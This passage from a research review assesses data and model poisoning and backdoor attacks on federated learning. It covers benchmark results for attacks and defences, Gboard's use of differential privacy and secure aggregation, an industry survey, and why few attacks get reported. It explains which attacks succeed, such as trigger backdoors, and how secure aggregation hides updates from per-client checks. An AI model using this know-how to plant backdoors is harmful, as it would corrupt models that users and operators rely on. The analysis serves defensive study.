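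Khan and colleagues also showed how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the dataset. With 20% attackers and the trimmed mean as the defence, accuracy fell by less than one point on handwritten digits but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. FLDetector detected every attacker on digits and Fashion-MNIST but none on FEMNIST. Many of the defences described so far have their best results on handwritten digits, and these findings are a reason to discount those results.

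Khan and colleagues re-tested FedRecover, Cao and colleagues' method for recovering a model after an attack. It restored accuracy on handwritten digits from 80% to 91%, close to the original 92%. But recovered models were still less accurate than models trained without an attack, by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 points on CIFAR-10. In one test, with 40 rounds of client work each, retraining from scratch reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover reached 76%. Khan and colleagues also consider the method unsuitable for phones, because most phones train too rarely to leave a useful history.

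Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran published backdoor and untargeted attacks on images, text and tables. They drew clients at random, gave them uneven data, and simulated slow devices and dropped connections. The attackers could not enlarge their updates. Under these conditions, results varied more between datasets and from round to round. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues averaged each attack's results over the last tenth of training to avoid judging it by one lucky round.

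These conditions still favour the attacker in one respect, because 1% to 10% of the 100 simulated clients were malicious, and even 1% is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate for data poisoning. Attacks that are already weak at 1% should be weaker at 0.1%.

However, one of the paper's arguments exaggerates how rarely attackers get to act. If the server draws a tenth of the clients per round, Chen and colleagues calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has a probability of $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular client trains in five rounds in a row. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that each of the five rounds includes at least one of them is about 13%.

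*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. Averaged over the defences and settings, label flipping succeeded 9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 27% on handwritten digits. A simple backdoor triggered by a fixed mark succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 73% on the digits, and barely changed overall accuracy. A data poisoner who wants a targeted effect therefore gains much more from using a trigger than from relabelling a class.

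The defences did much worse with uneven data. On handwritten digits, the average success rate of targeted attacks against Krum rose from 12% or 20% with even data, depending on the training algorithm, to 39% or 46% with uneven data. With FLTrust, which relies on clean examples held by the server, the rate stayed at 14% to 20% with uneven data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the server's data having the same distribution as the clients' data. Anyone replacing those examples with synthetic ones would need a similarly close match to expect the same protection.

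This comparison is less optimistic than the other two largely because all clients, including attackers, train in every round. The results are a better guide to a federation of a few organisations than to a phone network. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included an attack that uses a GAN or a diffusion model, so the generated-data attacks still lack an independent test under common conditions.

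### What operators have built

According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that federated applications used in practice in 2021. They cite accounts from Google, Apple, IBM and WeBank. More recently, Chen and colleagues listed the features of 14 federated learning platforms and found no explicit safeguard against poisoning in 11 of them. The other three offered robust aggregation rules such as Krum. However, a platform's features don't show which settings a company has switched on, and some of the 14 are only research simulators.

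The platforms also offer more protection than the list shows, because 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one person. In federated learning, differential privacy usually works by shortening long updates and adding random noise to their total. Shortening long updates is also the defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues found to work well, and it needs little computation.

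The Google white paper *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Gboard combines differential privacy with secure aggregation. Both are meant to protect privacy, but they also affect poisoning.

Suppose that $P$ is the probability that training without a certain device produces a model with some harmful property. Leaving out a small extra term, differential privacy guarantees that adding that device can raise the probability to at most

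$$e^{\varepsilon}P$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $k$ attackers working together, the limit becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}P$. If $\varepsilon=1$ and the harmful model would otherwise have a one-in-a-million chance, a single attacker can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten attackers could raise it to about 2%, and with 14 the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Differential privacy therefore gives a strong guarantee against one poisoned phone and almost none against a thousand, although the real effect of a thousand may be far below the limit.

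Secure aggregation makes the guarantee harder to enforce. The server sees only the total of the updates, so each phone normally has to shorten its own. A model poisoner can skip this step unless the system can verify the length of a hidden update, though a data poisoner can't interfere with it. Secure aggregation also rules out Krum and most of the other defences that inspect clients one by one, including the tests on synthetic data.

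The white paper predicts that trusted execution environments will play a larger role in supporting generative AI features. These are protected areas of a processor that let outsiders verify which program is running inside them. On phones, they could make model poisoning harder by confirming that the training software is genuine. They wouldn't stop data poisoning, because genuine software can still train on false examples.

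### What practitioners report

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning in industry about the attacks they had experienced and how much attacks worried them. The attacks they reported included poisoning, so in their judgement it occurs outside laboratories. The researchers found nothing that predicted which organisations were exposed to threats. Organisations that had been exposed or expected to become a target had more defences.

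The survey covers machine learning in general, so it can't show how common poisoning is in federated or peer-to-peer systems. Self-reports also miss attacks that victims didn't notice, and may include faulty data mistaken for sabotage. The sample of 139 is too small to measure rare attacks. If one practitioner in 200 had experienced a certain attack, a random sample of that size would have about an even chance of including no one who had experienced it.

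The survey suggests that organisations mainly defend against attacks they have experienced. If so, those that can't detect poisoning may see little reason to guard against it, which is a particular risk in federated learning.

### Why a clean record would prove little

*Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, states that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens. If no operator had announced an attack on a decentralised system, that would be weak evidence that none had happened.

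To confirm an incident, an operator would have to notice a problem, trace it to false data on particular devices and publish the finding. Backdoors and small losses of accuracy are easy to miss, and the operator can't search the devices for false examples. An attacker could also delete the examples after training.

A rough calculation suggests that a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that systems have not been poisoned. Suppose the operator of a poisoned system has a 10% chance of detecting the attack and, after detecting it, a 50% chance of announcing it. The chance of a public report is then 5%. If we initially put the chance that a particular system had been poisoned at 20%, the absence of a report would lower it only to about 19%. If attackers had poisoned 20 such systems, there would still be a 36% chance that no operator would announce an attack.

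A lack of reports is better evidence against attacks that users would notice themselves. If a popular keyboard app began suggesting an insult after a politician's name, thousands of people would see it, and someone would publish a screenshot. The operator might still not know whether the cause was poisoned data, a software fault or a phrase that many honest users had started typing.
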